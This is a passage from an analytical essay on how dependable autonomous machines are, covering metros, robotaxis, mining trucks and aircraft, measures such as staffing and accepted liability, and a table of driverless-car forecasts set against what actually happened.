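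But Mindell makes two claims. The first, that people remain somewhere in the system, is true of all seven machines in the table. It would also be true of almost anything that needs repair, so it is weak evidence about how dependable a machine is. The second is that dangerous machines need people present to keep them safe. Elevators and metros are counterexamples, and driverless taxis increasingly are too. Mindell asked in the interview who had demonstrated a fully autonomous car that was safer. That was a fair question then, but Waymo's crash record is now good evidence that it has done so on city streets. His examples also come largely from exploration, war and flight, where surprises are common and stopping is difficult, so we would expect human judgment to be more useful there.

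The rival view is that people can leave one operating domain after another, starting with the easiest. Metros fit this view well, as does Waymo's spread from Phoenix to other cities. Rio Tinto's driverless ore trains, which run on the company's own railway in the Australian outback, are a long-distance example. The IMO code similarly lets a ship change its mode of operation between phases of a single voyage, so it could cross an ocean with nobody aboard and take on a crew for the port.

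EASA's study shows a weakness in this view. Removing the operator from one domain at a time works when the machine can stop before it meets conditions it can't handle, but an airplane can't stop at 35,000 feet and wait for help. Although cruising is the easiest part of a flight and so should be the first that a pilot can leave, a serious failure can make it hard within seconds. Metros also show that success in one domain doesn't guarantee quick progress in the next, since over 90% of metro length still had drivers or attendants four decades after the first unattended lines opened. By then cost was probably a bigger obstacle than the technology.

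### What would count as the end?

One proposed sign of dependability is that a machine no longer needs remote help to stay safe. This follows from Zilberstein's distinction between strong and weak systems, and elevators clearly meet it. Driverless taxis are designed to meet it, but the San Francisco power cut showed that a car can keep its passengers safe while blocking an ambulance. A convincing test would cut off remote help to many cars at once on real streets, and count blocked intersections as well as crashes.

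A stricter test, suggested earlier for Waymo, is whether a fleet can grow without more support staff or slower responses. A fleet could grow from 3,000 cars to 30,000 with the same staff only if each car needed 90% less help. Mines don't pass this test. If each controller can plan the work of only 25 trucks, twice as many trucks need about twice as many controllers, even though every cab is empty.

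Some people treat a maker's acceptance of liability as a sign that a private car can drive itself dependably. In 2015 Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, promised that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. Such a promise is stronger evidence than an advertisement because the maker pays for the crashes. But the maker can also build that expense into its price. Suppose a car drives itself for 12,000 miles a year and causes one injury crash per million miles, at an average cost of $200,000. The maker would owe an average of $2,400 per car each year. If the car were ten times safer, the maker would owe $240, which it could easily add to a subscription. The maker could also limit its promise to slow traffic on dry freeways, or still require the owner to take over when asked. Accepting liability therefore shows that a company expects few expensive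 crashes under the conditions it sets, so the promise has to be judged together with those conditions.

The most visible sign that a machine has lost its operator is that it has no controls for a person to use. Zoox's taxis have no steering wheel, and in August 2026 EACON Mining Technology (2026) announced that its software was driving a mining truck with no cab at a mine in northern China. Removing the controls is a serious commitment, because nobody can climb in and drive the machine away after a fault, but it doesn't rule out remote driving. Some machines that rarely need a driver still have controls. Many driverless metro trains carry a locked panel so that staff can move a broken train, and Waymo's cars have steering wheels even though their driverless record is far longer than Zoox's.

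Staffing is the best of these signs for judging a whole service, provided the machine can already stay safe without help. Liability and missing controls show what risks a company will accept, but not how often its machines get stuck.

### Why the dates have been wrong

Companies and experts have been predicting driverless cars for a long time, and most of their dates have been too early.

| Forecast | Outcome |
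|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012: ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | Members of the public rode in Phoenix from 2017, with test drivers aboard; driverless rides opened to the general public there in 2020 |
| Ford, 2016: large numbers of taxis with no steering wheel or pedals by 2021 | Ford stopped funding its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022, and Argo closed |
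| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2016: a car will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip by then |
| Elon Musk, 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car |

Skeptics have been wrong too. Mindell expected fully autonomous vehicles in niches such as Disney World, college campuses and military bases, where conditions are well controlled and change little. But driverless cars now operate in central San Francisco, where conditions are far less controlled.

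One problem is that the forecasts seldom said where the cars would drive or who would be helping them. Brin's forecast was either right or three years too early, depending on whether a ride with a test driver counts. Companies that need investors also have a reason to name an early date. Removing the driver requires much more evidence than a demonstration, which needs only one good trip, because some failures may occur only once in millions of miles. Foretellix warned that the last few percent of automation can be the hardest part, even though a team that has automated nearly everything may reasonably feel almost finished.

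Forecasts about established machines have done better. International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025* looks close to RATP Dev's later count of more than 2,300 km, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same lines. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cited a forecast of more than 1,800 autonomous mine trucks worldwide by the end of 2025. The count that July was more than twice as high, though it included trucks equipped for autonomy but not yet using it. Metro planners could add up lines that cities had already ordered, and the mining forecasters were predicting sales of trucks that already worked, whereas the carmakers were predicting when they would solve problems that were still open.
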